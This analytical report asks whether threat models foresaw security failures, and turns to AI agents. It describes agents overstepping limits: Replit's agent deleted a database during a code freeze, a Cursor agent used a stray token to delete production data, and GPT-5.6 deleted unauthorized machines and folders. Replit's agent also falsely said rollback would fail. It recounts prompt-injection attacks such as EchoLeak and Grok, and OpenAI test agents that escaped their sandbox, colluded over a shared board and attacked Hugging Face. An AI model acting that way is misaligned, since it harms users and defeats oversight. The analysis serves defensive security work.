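| Blind spot | Cases | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted suppliers | SolarWinds, CrowdStrike | Good, with and without an attacker |
| Components that nobody examined closely | Log4j, ingress-nginx | Good |
| Old credentials | Exchange Online | One case |
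| Combinations of weaknesses | Ingress-nginx, Exchange Online, CrowdStrike | Good |
| Known risks left in place | externalIPs, Exchange Online | Good, but people had not forgotten the risk |
| Data treated as harmless | Log4j, ingress-nginx, CrowdStrike | Good |
| New uses that break old assumptions | OAuth | One case, unusually well documented |

The Kubernetes maintainers returned to the externalIPs problem repeatedly, warned users and built a tool, but for about five years they still decided that the drawbacks of a safer default outweighed its benefits. At Microsoft, staff had a good reason to stop replacing keys by hand after the outage, but not to leave the old key active for another two years. Setting a date to reconsider the decision might have helped in both cases.

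Three of these cases involved data treated as harmless, a category such lists usually omit. A log message, a routing rule and a file of detection rules each looked like something a program only reads, but each could change what the program did or make it crash. Prompt injection exploits a similar confusion between data and instructions.

More thorough threat lists would have helped with only some of these failures. The OAuth threat model did not include the mix-up attack, and the admission controller threat model did not include the takeover. In the other cases, federal agencies, Microsoft and the developers who ignored the advice on return addresses already had a warning or a control.

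### Does hindsight make the omissions look obvious?

A skeptic could object that any failure looks predictable once it has happened, and psychologists have good evidence for this. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), Fischhoff gave people a description of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how it had ended judged that outcome more likely than those who were not. They still gave it too high a probability when asked to answer as if they did not know the outcome. People who read about the 21st input in CrowdStrike's report also know the outcome, so they may overestimate how predictable the failure was.

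The objection is strongest for Log4j. The Board said in 2022 that a security review in 2013 might have found the flaw, but reviewers would have had thousands of other libraries to examine and no reason to start with the flawed feature. The objection also applies to the ingress-nginx takeover. The step from flooding an admission controller to taking it over seems short once we know about the attack, but none of the 18 threats in the earlier model includes that step.

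It has less force where somebody raised the problem beforehand. The government auditors criticized the agencies' handling of supply-chain risks before SolarWinds was in the news. The Kubernetes maintainers had warned about externalIPs for years. Fett and colleagues found the mix-up attack by analyzing the protocol, without an incident to prompt them. Their work shows that analysts could have found the attack with the right method, but perhaps not that the 2013 document should have included it, since the method required a detailed mathematical model of the web.

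Comparisons with other organizations also help show whether a risk was foreseeable. The Board asked other large cloud companies how they protected their signing keys and found safeguards that Microsoft lacked. If competitors were already replacing keys automatically, the risk was visible at the time.

None of this shows how many similar warnings were never followed by an incident, because investigators don't study old keys that nobody stole or neglected libraries that nobody attacked. An administrator who wanted to secure a Kubernetes cluster in October 2022 could have read about 12 unresolved audit findings, none of which mentioned ingress-nginx.

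## Were attacks through the content and tools an agent uses foreseen?

Prompt injection has the longest written record of any threat to AI agents. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces it to 2022, when Perez and Ribeiro showed that an attacker's input could replace a model's task or make it reveal its hidden instructions. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect form, in which hidden text on a web page made a chatbot override its rules. OWASP put prompt injection first in its 2023 list of risks for language-model applications and kept it there in the 2025 edition. A company that consulted the standard lists before deploying an agent in 2024 would almost certainly have seen it.

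Compromised tools appeared in lists of agent threats a little later. In February 2025, Huang's MAESTRO listed malicious code in a harness library as a threat. OWASP's list of agent threats had no separate entry for supply-chain compromise until December 2025, although its broader list for language models already had one.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs built a working attack on it, later called EchoLeak, and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the path:

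1. An outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts internal data into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's program loads the image automatically, and the request carries the data to the attacker's server.

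Microsoft had controls at three points along this path. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, but the email got past it because it read like a request to its human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed links written in one particular way. A browser policy blocked images from unapproved sites, but the approved sites included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received, so the attackers could use it as a relay.

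This was a demonstration, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published the details in June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, but the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

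Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused a concrete data leak from a production system. They seem too generous to Microsoft when they write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical. When the details came out, Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Copilot itself, reported to Microsoft in February 2024. A phishing email led Copilot to search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user still had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, six months before Aim Labs reported EchoLeak.

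EchoLeak therefore counts as named and acted on. It was also very nearly described, since the 2024 report covered the same product and most of the same path. Reddy and Gujral also match each step of the attack to an entry in OWASP's 2023 list, such as excessive agency or insecure output handling. They did this in hindsight, which makes matching easier, and the separate entries don't show how the steps connect. Microsoft needed someone to test whether an approved site could forward data to an unapproved one, and a longer list would probably not have helped.

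### A coding assistant's own extension

In July 2025, an intruder added code to Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, through the public repository for its extension to the editor Visual Studio Code. The code instructed the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and Amazon shipped it to users in a normal update. In its security bulletin, Amazon attributed the intrusion to an access token with overly broad permissions in its build system. Amazon also said that a syntax error had kept the code from running, so no customer's systems had changed.

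This was an actual attack that failed because the attacker made a mistake. The instructions in EchoLeak came in an email from a stranger, which an agent can at least treat with suspicion, but these arrived inside the program that runs the agent, with its vendor's approval.

Huang's list had included this type of threat five months earlier. In April 2025, Invariant Labs had also published a demonstration aimed at tool servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. In *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised*, rawveg recalls the demonstration as unsettling. No public evidence shows that Amazon had written down this attack path for its own extension. Amazon did have rules about who could change the code, but the token let the intruder bypass them. The case counts as named, with a badly configured control. It also resembles the SolarWinds attack of 2020.

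### Two cases from 2026

In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Attackers, not researchers, built these pages, which are evidence of attempts but not of losses. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for this purpose.

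In December 2025, seven months before Zscaler's discovery, Parker described how Chrome's agent defends against this situation by asking the user before it makes a purchase. Chrome had therefore described the threat and acted on it, and the same warning was available to developers whose agents can spend money without asking anyone.

In August 2026, Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa, showed that a web page with encrypted instructions could make Elon Musk's AI assistant Grok send a user's chats and personal information to an attacker. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) explains that safeguards that scan a page as fixed text don't recognize encrypted instructions. Reddy and Gujral had warned in September 2025 that attackers could disguise instructions by encoding them. Grok's developer had known about this particular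 flaw since June, but the attack still worked when the news appeared on 20 August, so the failure counts as described but not effectively acted on.

SC Media also mentions an attack from the same week in which a hidden input made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a password. By then, researchers had shown leaks from Copilot in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

| Case | Type of event | Named | Described | Acted on |
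|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Demonstration | Yes | Mostly, in a 2024 report to Microsoft | Yes, but every control failed |
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | Attack, no known damage | Yes | Not in public | Yes, but badly configured |
| Payment websites, July 2026 | Attempted attacks | Yes | Yes, for Chrome | Yes, in Chrome |
| Grok, August 2026 | Demonstration | Yes | Yes, to the developer in June | Not effectively |

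The type of threat was already known in each of these cases. However, these cases are all well documented, and an attack of an unforeseen type might be harder to recognize and so less likely to be documented.

### Why do known threats keep succeeding?

Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field and a careless program runs it. They send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent defense. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything the model reads ends up in one sequence of tokens, and the model can't reliably tell which instructions matter based on where they came from.

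Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside text with tags and telling the model not to obey anything between them. This probably helps, but the rule about the tags is itself an instruction, which the model may not follow. Filters can also fail, because there are endless ways to phrase a request.

Developers could avoid much of the danger by giving agents less access, but that would make the agents less useful. An assistant that can't read email from outside the company can't summarize a customer's emailed complaint. Reddy and Gujral note that Microsoft's fixes reportedly include options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts, and that this makes Copilot less useful. Product managers will often choose to keep the access, because removing it is sure to make the product less useful, while theft is only a risk.

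Agents also tend to get access one permission at a time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* discusses ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. A user had connected the feature to Gmail, and it could also browse the web. Each permission is reasonable for a research assistant, but together they let a crafted email make the agent collect personal details from the inbox and send them to an attacker by including them in a web address it visited. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might not have seen it on its own network. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no evidence of victims.

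Reviewing permissions one by one hides such combinations. Suppose a company approves nine tools for its agent: three that read private data, four that bring in text from strangers, and two that can send data out. The reviewers make nine decisions but create 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 three-tool combinations that could leak data. Some tools could leak data on their own. An email account, for example, provides private data, text from strangers and a way to send messages.

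Developers also have limited evidence that recommended safeguards work. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found 660 cases in which a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack. The safeguard had been directly tested against the attack in only 278 of these cases (42%), and strong protection was uncommon even then. The review also found that attackers often plant something well before it takes effect, for example in an agent's memory, so a single-session test may miss the attack.

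### How often do injections succeed now?

AI developers have begun to publish measurements, which vary greatly with the setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports several tests, most of which used an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeds.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with added safeguards | Scenarios broken with added safeguards |
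|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The added safeguards check what the agent reads for injected instructions and, in the browser test, also include auto mode's classifier. The browser attacks came from a fixed set first developed against an older model, which may partly explain the zero result.

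The coding results look alarming, but the test heavily favors the attacker. Gray Swan trained its tool on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. Anthropic points out that real attackers don't know the target's exact setup and risk detection if they try repeatedly. This is partly right, but an attacker who wants to break a widely sold product can buy a copy and practice on it without alerting any victim.

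Nearly all of the coding failures came through an unexpected source, the older model Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a classifier flags a request that might help with hacking. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through it. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard against malicious users therefore made the product easier to hijack. A threat model that lists each threat beside its own control would not show this. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

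Gray Swan also runs a benchmark of attacks submitted to public competitions (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic reports results on a version with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, where an attacker had a 0.1% chance of breaking Fable 5.1 in one attempt and a 1.0% chance in 15. For other developers' models, the chance in 15 attempts was 9.2% for the best model and between 24% and 53% for most. Anthropic left out models that the competitors had targeted directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse. The other developers' models may or may not have had additional safeguards.

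Even a 0.1% success rate can matter when an attack is easy to repeat. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. On average, about one agent would obey it, but in practice the same wording might fail in every inbox or succeed in many.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar gap in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6. Attacks typed directly into the chat rarely succeeded, but those that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

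Models are improving in some settings. In February 2026, an attacker with 200 attempts broke Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of computer-use scenarios without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. In September, the figure for Fable 5.1 was 14% (2 of 14). The February tests also found no successful attacks on Opus 4.6 in coding, but Gray Swan's newer tool now breaks several later models in nearly every coding scenario. A score of zero may only mean that the attacks weren't yet good enough.

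Good scores on the Gray Swan benchmark can also go out of date quickly. The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's September report, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, reported 4.8% for the same model. The testers had also switched on the handover to older models for the first time, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

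### Accepting the risk and limiting the damage

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, The Decoder reports. Developers who accept this argue that they should limit what a hijacked agent can do rather than try to recognize every malicious text. The security vendor Penligent finds this principle in OpenAI's guidance of March 2026, which compares the most effective injections to social engineering, the manipulation of people. Banks similarly limit how much one clerk can transfer, because clerks won't catch every fraud.

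One of OpenAI's controls, Safe Url, applies this to leaks. According to Blockchain News, it detects when an agent is about to send conversation data to a third party, then either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation or blocks the request. The control works regardless of why the agent is sending the data, so it could stop an injection whose wording is new to every filter. A simpler approach is to remove one of Willison's three conditions for a leak. An agent that reads private data and strangers' text can't leak the data if it has no way to send it out, though it can still give its user a wrong answer.

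A developer that expects some injections to succeed can still act on the threat by limiting the damage. In a risk document, this can sound like failing to act because the problem is unsolvable. Readers can tell the two apart by asking what the worst successful injection could reach.

Skeptics can point to EchoLeak, where two of the three controls that failed were meant to limit what Copilot could send out. Anthropic says that an attack on its agents must get past both the screening of what they read and the check on what they do. This combination is as strong as it sounds only if the two defenses fail independently, and an attacker who can test attacks repeatedly will look for one that gets past both. Asking users to confirm actions also relies on them reading what they approve, which many Claude Code users had stopped doing.

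The Amazon Q case shows a different limit, because a malicious extension can skip any confirmation step it was supposed to display. Only controls outside the agent's own software remain, such as a sandbox or a credential that opens only one repository, and the user often has to set these up. Willison addresses the warning about combining tools to users for a similar reason. Someone who connects a mailbox, a browser and a stranger's tool server to one agent may have created a system that no vendor has analyzed.

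## Were damaging mistakes with no attacker foreseen?

Agents also do serious damage when nobody is attacking them. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform that lets people create software by describing what they want. Replit's agent deleted the app's database. Nobody had planted instructions telling it to do so, and Lemkin had told it to stop making changes.

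### The Replit database

Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit, including its database of executives' contacts, and had worked with the agent for nine days, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody was supposed to change the software. The agent's instructions also included a rule to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", SFist (2025) reports. The agent deleted the production database, which held the app's real data, without showing him anything first.

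The freeze existed only as text in the agent's instructions. The agent still had permission to change the production database during ordinary development work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this should never have been possible.

The agent then told Lemkin that rolling back to an earlier version would not work. He tried it anyway and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts in an essay on undoing agents' mistakes. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. A more trusting user might have given up on the data.

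Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This is poor evidence of the cause, given Shostack's warning about such explanations.

Fortune (2025) lists Replit's changes after the Lemkin incident: automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code. The separation matters most because it works even if the agent ignores every instruction. Software teams kept test and production data apart long before AI agents existed, so an analyst could have recommended the separation without knowing anything about language models.

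### Two deletions in early 2026

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent (the editor Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the cloud provider Railway. It found a Railway access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one command. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

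Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data. The agent's rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, though the example the agent later quoted concerned only git, the program that tracks changes to code. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

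When Crane published his account about 30 hours later, he had only a three-month-old backup. Abdelwahab's retrospective for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the company later recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery.

Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletion through the API, the interface for programs, took effect immediately. Abdelwahab explains that Railway had built the API for automated scripts, whose commands are supposed to run once authenticated. Railway had therefore foreseen accidental deletion but guarded against it only on the website. That distinction made less sense once a program could delete something without a person having decided to.

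Railway had documented the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, a customer asks about a volume deleted on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replies that deletion through the API is permanent and quotes the documentation's warning. By 1 May, Railway (2026) had extended the 48-hour window to deletions through the API.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane complains that every token has full rights. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. None of these was limited to managing domains, which was all Crane needed. If the domains belonged to the production system, even the narrowest suitable token could probably have deleted the production volume.

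In the other case, the user was careless by his own account. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online learning community. He explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that in February 2026 he was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with the help of Claude Code. He used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems to match a written configuration. He added the new site to the configuration that already managed the course platform, which saved him $5 to $10 a month, according to Java Tech Enthusiast's *How a Tiny Cost‑Saving Decision Wiped Out 2.5 Years of Data*.

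Terraform can show a plan of what it will create and delete before it makes any changes. Grigorev did not review the plan before letting the agent apply the changes. A setup mistake on a new laptop had also left Terraform with the wrong information about which systems were live. Fortune (2026) reports that a cleanup meant to remove duplicates destroyed the course platform's network, services and database. AWS support helped Grigorev restore the data.

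Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". He says in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he teaches Terraform, so he must have known about the preview he skipped. A threat model that recommended reviewing plans would have added nothing to his knowledge. It would have helped more to require separate accounts and credentials for the two sites, which would have protected the course platform even when he was in a hurry.

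### How common are such accidents?

Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, offer the largest collection. They work for Cyera, which sells data security products and benefits if companies worry about their agents. They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and online discussions of production failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records and to select and group the relevant cases, then reviewed the results by hand.

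The researchers counted 344 verified cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an autonomous AI system directly harmed an organization with no outside attacker involved. The researchers cross-checked references but don't explain what made a case "verified".

| Kind of damage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Deleted data, code or cloud systems | 65 |
| Poor access control, bypassed safeguards or extra privileges | 59 |
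| Disrupted services or physical systems | 30 |
| Records or results silently made wrong | 23 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Lost or wasted money | 19 |

These figures add up to 218, not 188, and Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference. Some cases may appear in two categories, or the categories may include cases from outside the 188. Deletion is the most common kind of damage in the breakdown, but its exact share is uncertain.

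Some of the examples also fit poorly. In the Sears case, a publicly accessible database exposed a support chatbot's records, which sounds more like a storage mistake than something an agent did. Three incidents each involve a $47,000 bill, so they may be one story retold. Other cases are complaints by individual users on GitHub. But Halamish and Tokarev are probably right that companies keep many accidents private, especially when they can quietly reverse the damage.

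They found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. Greater public interest in such stories may explain part of the rise. Another vendor, StackGen, examined almost 180,000 public records and found at least nine cases since 2025 in which agents wiped data or destroyed live systems, according to Channel Dive. The gap between nine and 65 probably reflects what each company counted more than how often agents delete things.

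### Why a search for attackers misses accidents

At PocketOS, nobody wanted to destroy the database, so an analyst would have found no technique to look up in ATLAS and no attacker's goal to put at the root of an attack tree. Safety engineers use hazard analysis, which avoids this problem by starting from the loss.

STRIDE would have helped more. An analyst who imagined a thief using the developer's laptop could have asked what the Railway token allowed. A token intended for managing domains that can also delete databases belongs under elevation of privilege. The analyst might also have listed deleting the volume under denial of service, and then noticed that the company's recent backups would disappear with it. Someone who imagined only attackers could have seen both weaknesses, and the controls against them would also have prevented the accident.

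But the analyst would probably have given them a low priority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief has a 1% chance each year of getting the token from the developer's laptop. The developer also runs 2,000 agent sessions a year on that laptop, and in one session in 20,000 the agent uses the token to delete something. The chance of at least one such deletion in a year is 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^2,000, or about 10%. A company that considered only the thief would underestimate the danger roughly tenfold, even though it had found the right token.

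Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* criticizes the published lists more broadly for focusing on attackers. It notes that all seven failure modes Microsoft added to its taxonomy of agent failures in 2026 assume an attacker. It acknowledges that OWASP's Top 10 for agents includes the Replit deletion and a similar failure of Google's Gemini CLI, but argues that these are edge cases in a list built around adversaries.

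The standard lists did include accidents, although the complaint is fair about emphasis. OWASP's 2023 list for language-model applications had entries for overreliance and excessive agency. Excessive agency covers a model with too many functions, too much permission or too much autonomy, whatever causes it to go wrong. All the deletions above fit that entry, so the threat was on the list about two years before Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's data.

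A month before the PocketOS accident, Anthropic came closer to describing it, giving the example of an agent that searched for other credentials after a login error. The PocketOS agent used an Anthropic model but ran in Cursor, so the classifier Anthropic had built for Claude Code did not apply.

### A danger that OpenAI had tested for

A developer can identify and measure a danger and still miss the way it occurs. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's tests, has a section on accidental destruction of data. The test measured whether a model could complete a task without overwriting a user's changes. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. Both scored 0.44 when they also had to complete the task correctly. OpenAI had previously added instructions to be careful to the prompt, but for GPT-5.6 it relied on training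 instead, partly to let the model work more independently.

The system card also includes a case from OpenAI's own use of the model. A user authorized the model to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. When it couldn't find them, it deleted work on machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. Within days, according to Slashdot, the investor Matt Shumer reported that the model had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, and a software engineer reported losing a production database. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, described the usual cause in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. The model tried to point $HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, then deleted the personal folder by mistake. He said this happened most often when users had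 given Codex full access and were running it without a sandbox or automatic review.

OpenAI had therefore named accidental deletion and tested for one version of it, but the test covered a model overwriting edits during a task, not deleting everything in a personal folder. A user of an earlier model had already reported a closer case in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. The user says they asked Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project folder, but it started deleting the whole drive, and they lost about 700 gigabytes.

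The Decoder reports that OpenAI thinks such deletions should not happen even in unprotected mode. According to Renascence, by August Codex was checking the target of a deletion before deleting it, and OpenAI had closed off one way users could turn on full access by accident.

### Instructions, access and undo

Reports of these accidents often do not distinguish between an ambiguous instruction, access broader than the task required, and the lack of a way to undo the action.

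| Case | Unclear instruction? | Access too broad? | Could the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No, the freeze was explicit | Yes, to production data during development | Yes, though the agent denied it |
| PocketOS | No, nobody asked for a deletion | Yes, through an account-wide token | Only with the provider's help |
| DataTalks.Club | Partly, because Terraform had the wrong information | Yes, one configuration covered both sites | Only with the provider's help |
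| GPT-5.6 personal folders | Not reported | Yes, full access without a sandbox | Only from a separate backup |

Better wording would have helped little in these cases, because Lemkin's instruction was already clear and the user at OpenAI had named the three machines exactly. OpenAI attributes much of the misbehavior it found in coding work to eagerness to finish and a tendency to treat anything not explicitly prohibited as allowed. Nobody can write a list of prohibitions long enough to fix that. A threat model is written before users give their instructions, so it can't correct them, but it can include a rule that no important protection may depend on them.

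Broad access is the cause a threat model could most easily have fixed. The analyst has to list every credential the agent can reach. A list of only the credentials somebody gave the agent would have omitted the PocketOS token, which was in a file unrelated to the task. The analyst also has to check what each credential allows. Crane believed the token was only for domains, and analysts often leave that sort of security assumption untested.

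A threat model could also have addressed the lack of a way to undo deletions. The analyst doesn't need to know why an agent might delete something, only who could restore the data and how quickly. PocketOS couldn't change Railway's API, but it could have kept a recent copy of its database with another company.

A backup has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it. In November 2026, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor who had asked it to renumber pages. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude recovered them from Dropbox's version history, which Claude couldn't reach. But a backup can't make a leaked password secret again or recover money already spent, so limits on access and spending matter more for the 41 cases of exposed data and lost money in Cyera's table.

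Such limits also have to cover every route to the same action. One file-deletion command in Railway's documentation now refuses to run for an AI agent and requires a human. That check would not have stopped the agent at PocketOS, which sent its request straight to the API instead of using Railway's command-line tool.

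## Did OpenAI's security assumptions foresee the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No attacker had hijacked them. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. The model proves that the attack works by submitting a "flag", a piece of data that the program keeps hidden. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox.

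### What can be compared

OpenAI does not appear to have published a threat model for this test environment. The closest substitute is in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August 2026, about six weeks after the break-in. It lists three risks that the controls were meant to address: uncontrolled outbound traffic, connections to prohibited destinations, and too little ability to see or attribute what a model did on the network. OpenAI adds that the controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. That may well be accurate, but outsiders have no dated document to check it against.

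One public document, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), predates the break-in by two days. The card, dated 9 July, describes ExploitGym but not the network around it. Its threat model for cyberattacks covers three catastrophes: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. It considers attacks by states, terrorist groups, criminals, and less skilled people who go after poorly defended targets, but does not include the model itself as an attacker.

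Other chapters of the card describe behavior much closer to the break-in. When a job couldn't read its cloud files, GPT-5.6 Sol searched hidden caches for credentials and copied them to another machine without permission. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Sol an impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service using credentials that weren't sensitive, which set off a security alert at the institute. OpenAI had therefore already published smaller incidents similar to the break-in, but it presented them as findings about the model's behavior rather than as a threat to plan for.

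Sol also played the smaller part in the break-in. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that an internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. They investigated on OpenAI's premises for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It never meant to release the model, and the July system card doesn't cover it.

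### A package server that led outside

The test containers had no direct internet access, but agents sometimes needed to install software. They got it from an internal server running Artifactory, a commercial product that fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies. Every container could therefore reach a machine that could reach the internet. On a data flow diagram, the arrows from container to server and from server to registries would each look legitimate, so an analyst would have to read them together to see a route from the container to the internet.

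In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" and said its only network connection was the package server. Agents found ways to make that server send requests elsewhere on their behalf. By August, OpenAI had concluded that blocking direct internet access is not enough when agents can reach shared services that connect to the outside. The coding agent's diagram had the same weakness, because it showed where the shell was supposed to connect, not everywhere it could.

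A server with no outgoing connection that held only packages chosen in advance would have closed this route, whatever flaws Artifactory had, but it would have been less convenient for researchers. OpenAI acknowledged that the strict controls it introduced afterwards slowed its research. Those controls eventually included removing Artifactory from the test environment.

### Separate runs that were not separate

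OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own container, and assumed that they couldn't affect one another. But the agents used the same Artifactory server, which doesn't isolate its users' activity. Until early July, many of them also shared one credential. That seems inconsistent with OpenAI's stated aim of attributing what a model did on the network, although OpenAI may have had other ways to tell the agents apart.

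Agents noticed traces of each other on the server and started leaving messages there. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that agents took on distinct roles. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer later directed work by hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, such as trying to crash the program they were supposed to attack.

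Tests of single agents would not have revealed this behavior, because an isolated agent has nothing to gain from an experiment that ends its own run. They would also have understated the risk of an escape. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of finding a way out (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%. Probably only one or two agents would get out without a message board, but with a board, one successful agent could tell all the others how to follow.

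In May, agents created the message board using the access OpenAI had given them, and in July they needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages. They did not need a software flaw either time, so no patch would have removed the board. OpenAI also trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it now believes this training carried over to improvised channels.

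Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognized the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway, partly to help their peers. That makes the agents misaligned, and none of the five product threat models described misaligned agents in detail as a source of harm.

### Flaws that nobody knew about

The boundary also depended on ordinary software withstanding a model that was being tested for its ability to break software. Agents found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. An analyst can assume that such flaws exist, even without being able to list them, and work out what happens when an agent finds one.

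OpenAI had good reason to ask whether its model could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Its July system card reports a test by the security company Irregular in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges that involve finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current off-the-shelf products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also describes a test in which the company told the model to run code outside a sandbox, and the model found a flaw that allowed it. Irregular gives no date for the sandbox test, so OpenAI may not have known the result before the break-in.

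In the same card, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself, which was part of its case for rating the model below "Critical", its highest risk level. Seven weeks later, the company wrote that agents had successfully attacked hardened production systems. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because the internal model led the break-in and hundreds of agents pooled what they found. But a sandbox has to contain the most capable model inside it, including one the company never intends to release.

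### Unsolvable tasks and a check that may not have existed

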